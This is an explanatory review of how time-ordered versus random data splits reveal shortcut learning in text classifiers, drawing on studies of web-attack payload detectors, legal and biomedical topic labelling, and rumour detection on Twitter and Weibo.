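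This explanation is plausible, but a persistent token may or may not be a shortcut. SQL injection works by slipping commands to a database, so attacks from any year contain fragments of the database language SQL, and a classifier is right to rely on them. But a popular program can also attract the same type of attack for years, which makes its name a shortcut that stays predictive over time. A time-ordered split would not reveal this shortcut, just as it would not reveal the token in the 90/80 example that kept its link with the label. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to check which tokens the word-count classifier uses.

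*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) provides direct evidence that shortcuts of this kind can still work on data from after the cut date. The study tested detectors that decide which web requests need closer inspection. Some were trained on older exploits and tested on 423 exploits for vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026, converted from a vulnerability scanner's templates. The researchers also made harmless twins of the recent exploits by replacing the attack in each request with a legitimate value. The detectors trained on older exploits sent half or more of the twins for inspection. They had learned what a scanner's requests look like, and because the newer requests had a similar form, this shortcut raised their scores for detecting new attacks.

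Kisielewicz and colleagues found an even stronger cue of this sort in a public collection of web attacks. The software that comes with the collection sends every attack in the same plain request, while the harmless requests come from people browsing real websites. A classifier given only the outer form of each request (its method, address and parameter names), without the payload, separated attacks from harmless traffic perfectly. It had an AUROC of 1.000, where AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless request. When the researchers inserted each attack into a real request, so that both classes had the same outer form, the AUROC fell to 0.496, about the same as guessing.

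That cue separates attacks from harmless traffic, but all of the vendor's payloads are malicious, so it can't directly explain the results of Huang and colleagues. It does show how little a classifier can use the content of a web attack when an easier cue is available.

### Other causes of the loss

Huang and colleagues conclude that models trained on limited private datasets "learn superficial correlations that fail under realistic temporal shifts". *TESSERACT* (2024), an earlier paper on malware, supports the general idea, noting that a detector trained while a few malware families dominate may learn shortcuts. But Huang and colleagues didn't remove any tokens from the payloads, so their experiment can't show how much of the loss comes from such patterns, and at least four other factors could have contributed.

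The random split may have been too easy. It was stratified by type, so each type had the same share in training and test, but this doesn't keep payloads of the same threat together. Under an 80/20 split, a threat with 20 payloads has a 99% chance of appearing on both sides, and many threats probably have far more than 20. Boffa (2025), in *Language Models and Cybersecurity*, analysed a similar set of firewall records in which 2.06 million events shared 2,500 names, an average of more than 800 events per name. Unless the payloads were also grouped by threat, the random split almost certainly put the same threats on both sides, and a classifier could score well by recognising threats it had seen in training.

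This could also explain why the rare types did well under the random split. A classifier can learn little about what trojans have in common from only 72 payloads, but it can label a test payload correctly if the training set contains a near-copy.

Another possible cause is the choice of cut date. Boffa trained classifiers to rate the severity of firewall events on five levels, from a successful attack to a false alarm or other traffic. He compared a stratified random split with two cut dates six days apart in August 2023. The scores below are mean recall for classifiers that received the payload along with the network addresses, ports and protocol. The word-count column gives the best score among more than 50 conventional classifiers.

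| Split | Training examples | Word counts | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17,174 | 0.878 | 0.882 |
| Cut at 15 August | 42,245 | 0.681 | 0.728 |
| Cut at 21 August | 42,687 | 0.881 | 0.917 |

Most of the false alarms arrived between 15 and 19 August. With the earlier cut date, hardly any of them were in the training data, and the burst fell in the test data. With the later cut, the burst was in the training data. BERT's split gap was 15.4 points with the earlier cut and −3.5 with the later one. BERT had less than half as many training examples under the random split, so the negative gap doesn't mean that later events were easier. Huang and colleagues used a single cut date, and a burst of one threat just before or after it could have moved their scores considerably.

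This is more likely because the later payloads represent only 434 distinct threats. A classifier will tend to get all the payloads of one threat right or all of them wrong, so the test holds much less independent evidence than the number of payloads suggests. If every threat had the same number of payloads, an accuracy of 68% would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The real margin is probably wider because a few threats usually account for much of the traffic. In Boffa's data, the ten most common event names covered 35.6% of all events. A fall of more than 15 points is too large to dismiss as noise from the choice of threats, but SALM's lead of 0.3 points in macro-F1 could be such noise. If a rare type had five equally common threats in the test and a classifier recognised one of them without false alarms, its F1 for that type would rise from 0 to 33%, raising macro-F1 across the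 15 types by 2.2 points.

New attacks can also be hard to detect in their own right. Kisielewicz and colleagues withheld one family of attacks at a time from training and inserted all the attacks into the same kind of real request, which removed the outer form as a cue. ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, sent nearly all path traversal attacks for closer inspection when it had trained on that family, but between 50% and 81%, depending on the training run, when it hadn't. This test did not use dates, and it is harsher than the one by Huang and colleagues, whose later payloads used new techniques within known types. Still, an unfamiliar technique could cause some of the same trouble.

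Some labels may also be impossible to predict from the payload. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vendor's types mix techniques, outcomes and routes of attack, and that trojans, worms and webshells overlap. An attack that injects a command to execute code could reasonably belong to either of the two largest types. If analysts label such cases by habit, a classifier can learn the habit for familiar threats but has no basis for predicting how analysts will label new ones.

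*Enhanced Web Payload Classification Using WAMM* (2025) found even worse problems in a public dataset with 13 categories of attack. The request smuggling examples lacked the headers needed to carry out the attack, attempts to guess passwords looked just like ordinary logins, and another category contained a different attack from the one it was named after. After cleaning, only four types of attack remained, and SQL injection made up 87% of the attacks. Better labels removed one explanation for poor scores on rare types, but a classifier that did well only on SQL injection could still have high overall accuracy.

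### Experiments that would decide

The most useful addition would be a threat-disjoint random split, which ignores dates but puts all examples of a given threat in either the training set or the test set. Suppose accuracy were 90% under the ordinary random split, 72% under the threat-disjoint split and 68% under the time-ordered split. Then 18 of the 22 points between the highest and lowest scores would come from having the same threats in both sets, and at most 4 from the passage of time. If the threat-disjoint score were 88% instead, familiarity with particular threats would explain only 2 points, and something about the later period would have to explain the other 20.

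Studies of network traffic suggest that the effect could be large. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, tested models previously credited with up to 98% accuracy on encrypted traffic. When all packets from each connection stayed on the same side of the split, accuracy barely reached 40%. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, randomly splitting individual connections raised recall for attacks by up to 14 points compared with splitting by whole recordings.

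A threat-disjoint split would still not show which features the classifiers use. To find out, researchers could delete product names, file paths and server names from the payloads, then train and test again under both splits. They would need to keep fragments such as "../", which are part of the attack. If the classifiers had relied on the deleted strings as shortcuts, the random-split score should fall while the score on later payloads stays about the same or rises. Deleting equally common strings at random would provide a comparison, since any deletion removes information.

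Removing one suspect field may achieve nothing if other fields carry the same information. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, removing device addresses barely changed macro-F1, from 88.36% to 88.07%. Also removing port numbers and protocol details raised it to 92.58%, but scores varied by 6 to 8 points across three repetitions, so the improvement is uncertain. This second step also reduced recall for DNS beaconing from 27.78% to zero. The drop alone doesn't show whether the deleted fields were shortcuts or the only real evidence of the attack.

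Swapping program names would give a clearer answer than deleting them, and it needs no retraining. A researcher could take a traversal attack on the gallery program and replace "gallery" with the name of a program whose training payloads were mostly injection attacks. The "../" sequence stays, so the correct label is still traversal. If the classifier's prediction changes from traversal to injection, it is relying on the name.

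To help separate the two ways the large classes mask failure, researchers could cut code execution and injection to a few hundred training payloads each, leave the later test set unchanged, and compare recall for each type. If the large types then failed on later payloads as the rare ones did, they had done well before because their training payloads covered so many threats. If they still did well, a few persistent tokens were probably enough to identify them. If recall on the rare types improved, that would suggest the imbalance in training had contributed to their failure, though 72 trojans may be too few to learn from in any case.

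The test set should keep its natural mix of classes during this experiment, since a change in class shares alone can move F1. Changing the training mix is legitimate, but *TESSERACT* (2018), the original version of the malware study, reports that a detector makes the fewest errors overall when its training data have the same class shares as the data it will classify. A gain in recall for rare attacks may therefore come with lower accuracy.

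## How time affects common and rare labels in laws and biomedical articles

The web-attack classifiers did well on almost every type of attack under the random split, so their low macro-F1 on later payloads was a weakness that the random split had not shown. Many other classifiers do badly on rare labels even under a random split. To measure how much worse they do on later data, researchers need both micro-F1 and macro-F1 under both splits. *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2022) reports all four scores for UK laws, EU laws and biomedical articles.

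The task is to assign topics to documents, each of which can have several. A classifier might take a shortcut by recognising transport laws from the name of a government department, which most of them mention until a reorganisation replaces it.

Each collection has a small set of broad topics and a larger set of narrower ones. Chalkidis and Søgaard trained small versions of BERT on the oldest documents and used the development documents, from the years in between, to decide when to stop training.

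| Collection | Documents | Training | Development | Test | Small label set | Larger label set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws | 36,500 | 1975–2002 | 2002–2008 | 2008–2018 | 18 | 69 |
| EU laws | 65,000 | 1958–2010 | 2010–2012 | 2012–2016 | 20 | 100 |
| Biomedical articles | 100,000 | 1964–2015 | 2015–2018 | 2018–2020 | 16 | 112 |

### Changes in micro-F1 and macro-F1

The paper reports two slightly different sets of baseline scores. For the larger UK label set, for example, micro-F1 on later laws is 69.2 in one set and 66.7 in the other. The scores below come from the paper's direct comparison of the two splits.

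| Collection and label set | Micro-F1, random | Micro-F1, time-ordered | Drop | Macro-F1, random | Macro-F1, time-ordered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws, small | 89.3 | 80.4 | 8.9 | 87.5 | 75.3 | 12.2 |
| UK laws, larger | 78.2 | 69.2 | 9.0 | 45.6 | 36.6 | 9.0 |
| EU laws, small | 86.8 | 79.3 | 7.5 | 76.5 | 64.4 | 12.1 |
| EU laws, larger | 77.6 | 68.4 | 9.2 | 49.8 | 40.4 | 9.4 |
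| Biomedical, small | 86.5 | 86.0 | 0.5 | 75.9 | 74.9 | 1.0 |
| Biomedical, larger | 71.9 | 68.6 | 3.3 | 48.2 | 47.1 | 1.1 |

With the small legal label sets, macro-F1 fell by 3 to 5 points more than micro-F1, which suggests that performance fell more on the less common topics. Even among the EU's 21 top-level topics, the most common has 50 times as many documents as the rarest (Liu, Han and Huang, 2025, *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts*).

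On the larger legal sets, micro-F1 and macro-F1 fell by about the same amount from the random split to the time-ordered one. For UK laws, macro-F1 was 32.6 points below micro-F1 under both splits. For EU laws, the difference was 27.8 points under the random split and 28.0 under the time-ordered one. The classifier was already weak on rare topics under the random split, probably because it had seen too few examples of them. Measuring the effect of time therefore requires comparing each metric across the two splits. Chalkidis and Søgaard write that time widens the difference between micro-F1 and macro-F1, but their scores clearly support this only for the small legal sets.

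Equal drops don't prove that time had little effect on rare topics, because a label's F1 can't fall below zero. Suppose half the labels score zero under both splits and the other half fall from 90 to 72. Macro-F1 falls by only 9 points, from 45 to 36, although every label the classifier could recognise lost 18. Something like this may have happened with the larger legal sets, since the classifier scored zero on many of the 100 EU topics in the time-ordered test. Drops that are equal in points can also be unequal as proportions. On the larger UK set, macro-F1 lost 20% of its value and micro-F1 lost 12%.

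For the larger biomedical set, micro-F1 fell three times as much as macro-F1. Perhaps the common topics lost the most, or some rare topics improved and offset losses elsewhere. Micro-F1 can also fall when no topic's F1 has changed, if the later articles contain more of the topics that the model classifies poorly. Scores for individual topics under both splits would show which of these happened, but the paper doesn't report them.

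Chance differences between training runs are too small to explain the legal drops. Each test score comes from the best of three runs, judged on the development documents. Across those runs, the standard deviation of macro-F1 on the development documents was 0.6 or 0.7 points for five of the six label sets. The biomedical macro-F1 drops of about one point could therefore be due to chance. The exception was the larger UK set, which had a mean of 27.7 and a standard deviation of 19.6, consistent with two runs at about 41.5 and one at zero. A run with a macro-F1 of zero must also have a micro-F1 of zero, but micro-F1 varied by only 0.3 points, so the zero is probably a recording error.

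### Why the biomedical scores hardly fell

On the small EU set, micro-F1 was 86.8 under the random split, 82.7 on the development laws from 2010–2012 and 79.3 on the test laws from 2012–2016. The corresponding biomedical scores were 86.5, 86.3 and 86.0. The EU classifier seems to have been less accurate on laws further from its training period, while the biomedical classifier's accuracy barely changed over a similar number of years.

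To explain the biomedical classifier's results, Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that it had more training data and that most of its topics were well represented. The amount of data alone seems a weak explanation, since the biomedical classifier had 80,000 training documents and the EU classifier had 55,000. Good coverage of the topics is more plausible, because many examples of a topic give the classifier more than one way to recognise it.

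A change in label shares does not predict the drops. The researchers measured this change using the Wasserstein distance between the label shares of the training and test sets, which is larger when more of one distribution has to move to match the other. They then divided the distance under the time-ordered split by the distance under the random split. The ratio was 29 for the small biomedical label set, 8 for the small UK set and 9 for the small EU set. The biomedical set had the largest relative shift but almost no drop in either metric.

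This evidence is weaker than it looks. A random split of 100,000 articles with 16 broad topics probably leaves the label shares almost identical, so a distance 29 times larger may still be small, and the paper doesn't report the distances themselves. The stable biomedical scores also can't rule out shortcuts that persist over time, such as a journal's stock phrase that accompanied the same topic before and after 2015.

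### Later evidence on rare labels

The wording of laws also changes. In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) compared the vocabulary of training and test documents that share a label, using a measure that is zero when word frequencies are identical. For the small EU label set, the average distance from the test laws was 0.379 for the older half of the training laws and 0.288 for the newer half. UK laws showed the same pattern. A change in label shares can't by itself explain this, since the comparison is within each label. But the measure counts all words, so it can't distinguish a renamed department from a new technical term that belongs to the topic.

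Santosh and colleagues also trained one classifier on each half and tested both on the same later laws. This measures the effect of age more cleanly than a split gap does, because the test set and the number of training documents stay the same.

| Label set | Micro-F1 gain from the recent half | Macro-F1 gain from the recent half |
|---|---|---|
| UK laws, small | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| UK laws, larger | 2.5 | 1.8 |
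| EU laws, small | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| EU laws, larger | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Training on more recent laws improved both metrics by similar amounts, so rare topics did not clearly benefit more than common ones. The UK gains in macro-F1 were smaller than the variation between training runs. Adding the older half of the laws to the recent half still improved results on every label set, raising macro-F1 from 64.1 to 67.7 on the small EU set.

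Old examples may matter even more for very rare labels. In *Bridging the Version Gap*, Liu and Nguyen (2026) trained a model to assign diagnostic codes from ICD-10, an international disease classification, to clinical documents. Adding documents labeled with codes from the previous version, ICD-9, raised micro-F1 on 18,000 rare ICD-10 codes by 27%, even though the two versions don't match. The experiment didn't use a time-ordered split, but it suggests that for rare codes, having too few examples can be a bigger problem than having old ones.

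In *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, Liu, Han and Huang (2026) tested classifiers over longer intervals. They trained classifiers on the earliest period of each collection, such as EU laws from 1958–1985, and tested them on held-out documents from that period and from the latest one. They also trained others on the latest period. Their scores can be used to compare how the same classifier does on different periods, and how classifiers trained on different periods do on the same test set.

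| Collection | Old classifier's drop from its own period to the latest: micro-F1 | Same drop: macro-F1 | New classifier's lead over the old one on the latest documents: micro-F1 | Same lead: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU laws | 16.6 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 25.0 |
| Clinical notes | 6.5 | 6.9 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Computer science abstracts | 16.5 | 8.8 | 26.3 | 30.7 |

For the computer science abstracts, whether time seems to affect rare fields more than common ones depends on the comparison. The old classifier's macro-F1 fell by about half as much as its micro-F1, which suggests that rare fields were less affected, but macro-F1 also had less room to fall because it was only 43.7 on abstracts from the classifier's own period. On the latest abstracts, the old classifier trailed the new one by more in macro-F1 than in micro-F1. Part of that gap may come from different amounts of training data,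 since the periods differ in size. The clinical and computer science collections also include only the 50 and 30 most frequent labels, respectively, so neither collection covers truly rare ones.

A larger drop in macro-F1 appears more consistently with misinformation posts. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) repeated a 2023 experiment by Stepanova and Ross on Reddit posts. The classifier used each post's title and image to sort it into either two classes or six, with the six including satire and manipulated content.

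| Task | Micro-F1, random | Micro-F1, time-ordered | Drop | Macro-F1, random | Macro-F1, time-ordered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 88.6 | 85.3 | 3.3 | 88.1 | 82.0 | 6.1 |
| Six classes | 84.9 | 83.0 | 1.9 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 6.4 |

Guan, like Stepanova and Ross, concludes that performance fell disproportionately on the minority classes. That is probably right, but changes in class shares may account for much of the effect. In a further experiment, Guan trained separate classifiers on 60-day windows of posts and grouped the windows into 11 consecutive periods. One of the six classes, imposter content, was absent for more than the first two years. The more two periods differed in class shares, the worse a classifier from one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.878. Class shares were not the whole explanation, because classifiers still scored nearly 4 points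 higher on windows from their own period after Guan adjusted for class shares and the time between windows.

### Training methods that raise rare-label scores

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all documents, so rare topics have little influence. Chalkidis and Søgaard tested several alternatives, of which Invariant Risk Minimization and Spectral Decoupling did best overall. Other researchers had designed both methods to make networks rely less on misleading or dominant features, so their success may suggest shortcuts but doesn't prove them.

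Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine photographs of cows from two countries. Green pasture appears in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other, while a cow's shape identifies it in both. The link between pasture and cows varies, which marks it as a possible shortcut. Shuffling all the pictures together, as a random split does, destroys this information. The method instead keeps the data in separate groups, called environments, and minimises

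total loss = Σₑ [ Rₑ + λ × (dRₑ/dw)² ], evaluated at w = 1

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, w multiplies all the classifier's scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when slightly rescaling the scores would not reduce the loss in any environment.

Suppose a token predicts the right class 90% of the time in one period and 60% in another. For a classifier that used only this token, the ideal weight would be 2.20 in the first period and 0.41 in the second. No single weight is ideal for both periods, and a strong enough penalty makes the classifier ignore the token. A meaningful cue that is right 80% of the time in both periods has an ideal weight of 1.39 in each, so the classifier can use it without penalty.

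Spectral Decoupling comes from the research on gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature leaves too little error for the network to learn others. In the version that Chalkidis and Søgaard used, the loss is

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of the squared scores

The ordinary loss falls as the scores for correct labels rise, while the penalty grows with the size of the score. If λ is 0.05, their sum is lowest at a score of 1.63, where the network is 84% confident. Once easy examples reach that score, more confidence on them no longer lowers the total, and only the other examples can reduce it further. *Gradient Starvation* proposes this penalty as a replacement for weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

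Chalkidis and Søgaard combined both methods with balanced sampling, which makes rare labels appear more often during training. For Invariant Risk Minimization, they also weighted every label's loss equally. The table shows macro-F1 on later documents for the larger label sets. These scores come from the paper's comparison of training methods, so the baseline for EU laws differs slightly from the one above.

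| Training method | UK laws | EU laws | Biomedical articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.6 | 40.7 | 47.1 |
| Balanced sampling only | 38.8 | 54.7 | 49.2 |
| Balanced sampling and equal weight for each label | 56.1 | 50.4 | 52.5 |
| Invariant Risk Minimization | 59.6 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Spectral Decoupling | 59.8 | 52.5 | 53.8 |

The gains were largest for rare labels. For the rarer half of the UK topics, macro-F1 rose from 17.0 with ordinary training to 56.3 with Invariant Risk Minimization and 57.2 with Spectral Decoupling. For the more common half, the gains were about 7 points. On all three collections, both methods had a higher macro-F1 on later documents than ordinary training had under the random split. They must therefore have corrected a weakness that ordinary training has even without a time gap between training and test documents.

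Much of the improvement came from simpler changes. On UK laws, balanced sampling and equal weights accounted for 19.5 of the 23 points gained with Invariant Risk Minimization. On EU laws, balanced sampling alone did almost as well as Invariant Risk Minimization and better than Spectral Decoupling. The penalty in Invariant Risk Minimization added 3.4 to 4.4 points to the gains from sampling and equal weights.

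Even this added gain is only indirect evidence of shortcuts, because Chalkidis and Søgaard used labels as the groups, not periods or sources. Their penalty measures how well the scores fit the documents with each label. It does not compare a token's link with a label in 1980 and in 2000, so it cannot directly detect a change in that link. They attribute the gains mainly to less "label degeneration", in which a network specialises in a few frequent labels and ignores the rest, and explicitly distinguish this from learning spurious correlations.

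Two other results support their explanation. When they gave BERT a separate attention mechanism for each label, macro-F1 on the larger EU set rose from 40.7 to 49.0 under ordinary training, with no penalty against shortcuts. They also tested the methods on hospital discharge summaries, using a random split because anonymisation had scrambled the dates. With 184 diagnostic categories, macro-F1 rose from 10.3 to 18.3 with Invariant Risk Minimization and to 16.1 with Spectral Decoupling, so the methods help rare labels even without a time-ordered split. These scores assume that the paper's table has its micro-F1 and macro-F1 headings swapped, as the values suggest.

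Santosh and colleagues later applied Invariant Risk Minimization with time periods as the groups, which is closer to the method's original purpose. With a single cut date, the method lowered macro-F1 on three of the four legal label sets and raised it on the small UK set. Averaged over many cut dates, it did worse than ordinary training on all four. On a set of human rights cases, it raised average micro-F1 from 69.3 to 76.3 but lowered macro-F1 from 51.4 to 48.7.

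These results offer little support for the idea that tokens with unstable links caused most of the loss on later laws, but they don't rule it out. The method can detect an unstable link only if the link varied during the training period. If a department kept its name throughout those years and lost it after the cut date, the training data would have contained no sign of the change.

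## Rumours on social media and topics shared by training and test data

Laws and biomedical articles cover mostly the same topics for decades, so a classifier's older training documents usually include the topics of newer ones. Rumours tend to cluster around single events, such as a shooting or a plane crash. Once people stop posting about an event, its names and phrases help little in classifying new posts.

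Researchers usually define a rumour as a claim that circulates before anyone has confirmed it, so a rumour can turn out to be true. Some classifiers separate rumours from other posts, while others predict whether a rumour is true, false or unverified. *It's about Time* tests three types of model, including logistic regression and BERT, on three datasets from Twitter (Twitter 15, Twitter 16 and PHEME) and one from the Chinese platform Weibo. The models take only the original post as input, without the replies.

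In Twitter 16 and Weibo, the classes come from different periods, so a single cut date would give the training and test sets very different mixes of classes. The researchers instead gave each class its own cut date, which keeps the mix the same in both sets but doesn't fully separate them in time. For example, if rumours run from January to June and other posts from May to October, the training set will contain ordinary posts from July while the test set contains rumours from June. Some events can therefore still appear in both sets.

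On Twitter 16, BERT's F1 fell from 91.5 under the random split to 47.2 under this class-by-class split, while on Weibo it fell only from 91.2 to 87.5. The random-split scores were almost identical, so one could not tell from them which classifier would fail on later posts.

### How an event gives away the label

How researchers build these datasets can tie a label to an event. *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter, 2016) describes the PHEME dataset of 5,802 tweets about five news events. Journalists marked each tweet as a rumour or not, and when a tweet repeated a story they had already checked, they gave it the same label. This is sensible, but it lets a classifier get the label right by recognising the story.

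*Is Dynamic Rumor Detection on social media Viable?* (2021) describes a larger version of PHEME that covers nine events and 6,425 tweets. One event is a hoax about the footballer Michael Essien catching Ebola. If a random split puts tweets about the hoax in both the training and test sets, the word "Essien" is an excellent clue to the label, but it won't help a classifier detect the next hoax.

The text of a post may offer few better clues. During the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, over the police shooting of Michael Brown, some tweets hedged with words such as "reportedly", which a classifier can reasonably use. Others stated as fact that Brown had been involved in a robbery, and nothing in their wording showed that this was still a rumour at the time.

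A name can also come to predict the opposite label. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) counted how many Weibo news posts naming particular people, places and companies were fake. Only 3% of the 29 posts about Donald Trump from 2010–2017 were fake, compared with 67% of the 144 posts from 2018. For Hong Kong, the share fell from 73% to 27%.

To make detectors rely less on names, Zhu and colleagues trained a second network alongside each detector and gave it only the names. They combined the two networks' scores during training so that the second network, rather than the detector, would learn whatever the names predicted. They discarded the second network before testing. On Weibo items from 2018, this raised macro-F1 by 1.1 to 2.6 points across five detectors. Some of the gain may come from another part of the method, which randomly removed or masked words during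 training. Even the full gain is much smaller than the drop on Twitter 16, so names alone may not explain most of that drop.

### Near-identical posts

People often copy a rumour word for word. On Weibo, for example, two users posted identical text about the death of a famous actor. As with web payloads from the same threat, a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set.

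Near-duplicates explain little of the gap on Twitter 15. *It's about Time* counts 35 in the random test set. BERT classified 102 of the other 114 posts correctly, an accuracy of 89%, which is still 32 points above its 57% under the time-ordered split. If BERT classified all 35 near-duplicates correctly, its accuracy on the full random test set would be 92%, so removing them lowered the score by at most about 2.5 points.

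For the other datasets, a rough calculation shows how common near-duplicates would have to be to explain the whole gap. Suppose BERT gets every near-duplicate right and does no better on the remaining posts than it does on later ones. Then

required share = (random score − time-ordered score) / (100 − time-ordered score)

To explain the whole gap, copied posts would have to make up 84% of the Twitter 16 test set, calculated as (91.5 − 47.2) / (100 − 47.2). For Twitter 15 the required share is about 80%, while the actual share was 23%. For Weibo it is only 30%, so copied posts could plausibly account for much of its small gap. The Twitter 16 and Weibo figures are approximate because the calculation treats F1 as accuracy.

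Small samples can't explain the Twitter 15 result either. With 114 posts in one test and about 149 in the other, the 32-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. The real margin is wider because a classifier tends to get posts about the same event all right or all wrong, but it is probably not three times as wide. Twitter 15 was split at a single date, so a change in the proportion of posts in each class could have contributed to the difference. Such a change can't explain the 44-point drop on Twitter 16, where each class was split separately to keep the proportions fixed.

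The most likely explanation for the rest is that posts about the same event share vocabulary. Two people can describe the same siege in different sentences and still use the same place names, hashtags and surnames. Deleting near-duplicates leaves these posts in both the training and test sets.

### Training on new posts and testing on old ones

Later posts might also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to topic. To test this, researchers can reverse the time-ordered split by training on the newest posts and testing on the oldest. If newer posts are simply harder, the score should be lower than on a random split when the test posts are the newest and higher when they are the oldest. If the two periods don't share topics, the score should be lower in both cases.

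Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, a follow-up to *It's about Time*. They trained on 70% of the posts, used 10% for development and tested on 20%. The table shows BERT's accuracy. Weibo 16 is the older of two Weibo datasets, and Sun-MM contains tweets with images.

| Dataset | Random | Forward | Backward | Drop, forward | Drop, backward | Average drop |
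|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 61.5 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 24.8 | 24.9 |
| Twitter 16 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 42.8 | 21.8 | 17.0 | 19.4 |
| Weibo 16 | 91.8 | 88.9 | 80.9 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| Weibo 20 | 92.0 | 73.8 | 89.8 | 18.2 | 2.2 | 10.2 |
| Sun-MM | 83.9 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 13.1 | 3.2 | 8.2 |

The Twitter scores are lower than in the earlier study, probably because BERT had to sort tweets into four classes: true rumours, false rumours, unverified rumours and non-rumours. Random guessing scored about 24% on both datasets.

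Accuracy fell in both directions on every dataset. On Twitter 15, the two drops were nearly equal, as they would be if unshared topics caused them. On Weibo 20 and Sun-MM, accuracy fell more in the forward direction, so something besides topic made the newer posts harder to classify or the older training data less useful. On Weibo 16, accuracy fell more in the backward direction.

If unshared topics lower scores equally in both directions, and the newest posts are harder than average by as much as the oldest are easier, the average of the two drops estimates the effect of unshared topics. Half the difference between the drops estimates the effect of newer posts being harder. This attributes about 10 points to topics and 8 to difficulty for Weibo 20, and all 25 points to topics for Twitter 15. These assumptions won't hold exactly in real data, but a forward split alone can't separate the two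 effects at all.

Differences in class balance probably didn't cause the drops on Weibo. BERT's accuracy and its mean recall across classes are almost identical under every split, which suggests that both classes were equally common in every test set.

### Removing the text of the post

Mu and colleagues also removed the original posts from the input to test whether the gap would disappear. One of their classifiers combined a post's words with details of the account, such as its number of followers and whether the platform had verified it. The table shows this classifier's accuracy with and without the text.

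| Dataset and split | Account details only | Account details and text | Gain from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15, random | 38.3 | 73.9 | 35.6 |
| Twitter 15, forward | 37.5 | 41.3 | 3.8 |
| Twitter 15, backward | 36.1 | 35.3 | −0.8 |
| Twitter 16, random | 34.3 | 70.9 | 36.6 |
| Twitter 16, forward | 41.7 | 37.3 | −4.4 |
| Twitter 16, backward | 32.8 | 38.0 | 5.2 |

The text raised accuracy by about 36 points under random splits and by an average of one point under the four time-ordered splits. Almost everything this classifier learned from the text was therefore specific to the period it came from. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of split alone, because it shows which part of the input is responsible.

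Images seem to work in the same way. A network given only the Sun-MM images had a macro-F1 of 0.68 under the random split, but 0.51 in both time-ordered tests, the same as random guessing. Mu and colleagues found that rumours about the same event, such as a plane crash, often came with similar pictures.

Removing the text did not close the gap on Weibo. A network that used only the comments on Weibo 16 scored 92.9% under the random split, 93.8% forward and 73.0% backward. Comments on false rumours often contained words such as "false" and "really?", so the network may have relied on other users' debunking. This cue is meaningful, but it is available only after people have started to doubt the claim.

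Classifiers trained on Weibo 16 may still rely on shortcuts, even though their accuracy drops little under the forward split. The dataset's false rumours come from Weibo's fact-checking platform and its non-rumours from mainstream news outlets, so a classifier can do well by telling news outlets from other accounts. With account details alone, the classifier in the table scored 88.7% under the random split and 93.6% on later posts. Adding the text lowered its score on later posts to 82.3%. An account's record may be fair evidence of its reliability, but a classifier that mainly recognises news outlets would miss a false rumour that one of them repeats. The usual forward split didn't reveal this weakness, but under the backward split, accuracy with account details alone fell to 68.3%.

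### Shared vocabulary

To measure how much topics overlap, Mu and colleagues compared the sets of distinct words in the training and test posts. One of their measures, intersection over union, divides the number of words that occur in both sets by the number that occur in either:

overlap = words in both sets / words in either set

The random split had the highest overlap between training and test data on every dataset. On Twitter 15, the overlap was 19.6% under the random split, 11.2% under the forward split and 11.7% under the backward split. Across datasets and splits, overlap and BERT's accuracy had a correlation of 0.865.

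This correlation overstates how well overlap predicts the effect of a split. The Twitter datasets have both the lowest overlap and the hardest task, with four classes instead of two, and this alone would produce a correlation. Within a dataset, overlap and accuracy are less closely related. On Weibo 20, overlap was 20.9% forward and 21.8% backward, but accuracy was 73.8% forward and 89.8% backward. On Sun-MM, accuracy was 10 points higher in the direction with slightly less overlap. A count of shared words also gives "police" the same weight as a suspect's surname, although only the surname is likely to identify a story.

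### Holding out a whole event

A leave-one-event-out test keeps training and test topics apart more reliably than a cut date. It is a group-disjoint split in which researchers train on all events but one, test on the remaining event, and repeat this for each event. Khoo, Chieu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions*, used it on PHEME to test models that predicted whether rumours were true, false or unverified from the tweets and their replies. Their best model had a macro-F1 of 39.5 on this test and 77.4 under a random split.

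The held-out event isn't always the latest. When the test event is Ferguson, from August 2014, the other four events all happened later. The passage of time therefore can't easily explain the 38-point gap, which Khoo and colleagues attribute to features specific to each event.

Differences in class shares are harder to rule out as a cause of the gap that Khoo and colleagues found. In the data that Zubiaga and colleagues collected, rumours made up 22% of tweets about the attack on the newspaper Charlie Hebdo and 53% of those about a shooting in Ottawa. A classifier that detected 60% of rumours and wrongly flagged 20% of other tweets would have an F1 for rumours of 0.52 on the first event and 0.67 on the second. The shares of true, false and unverified rumours may vary just as much, which could explain some of the gap.

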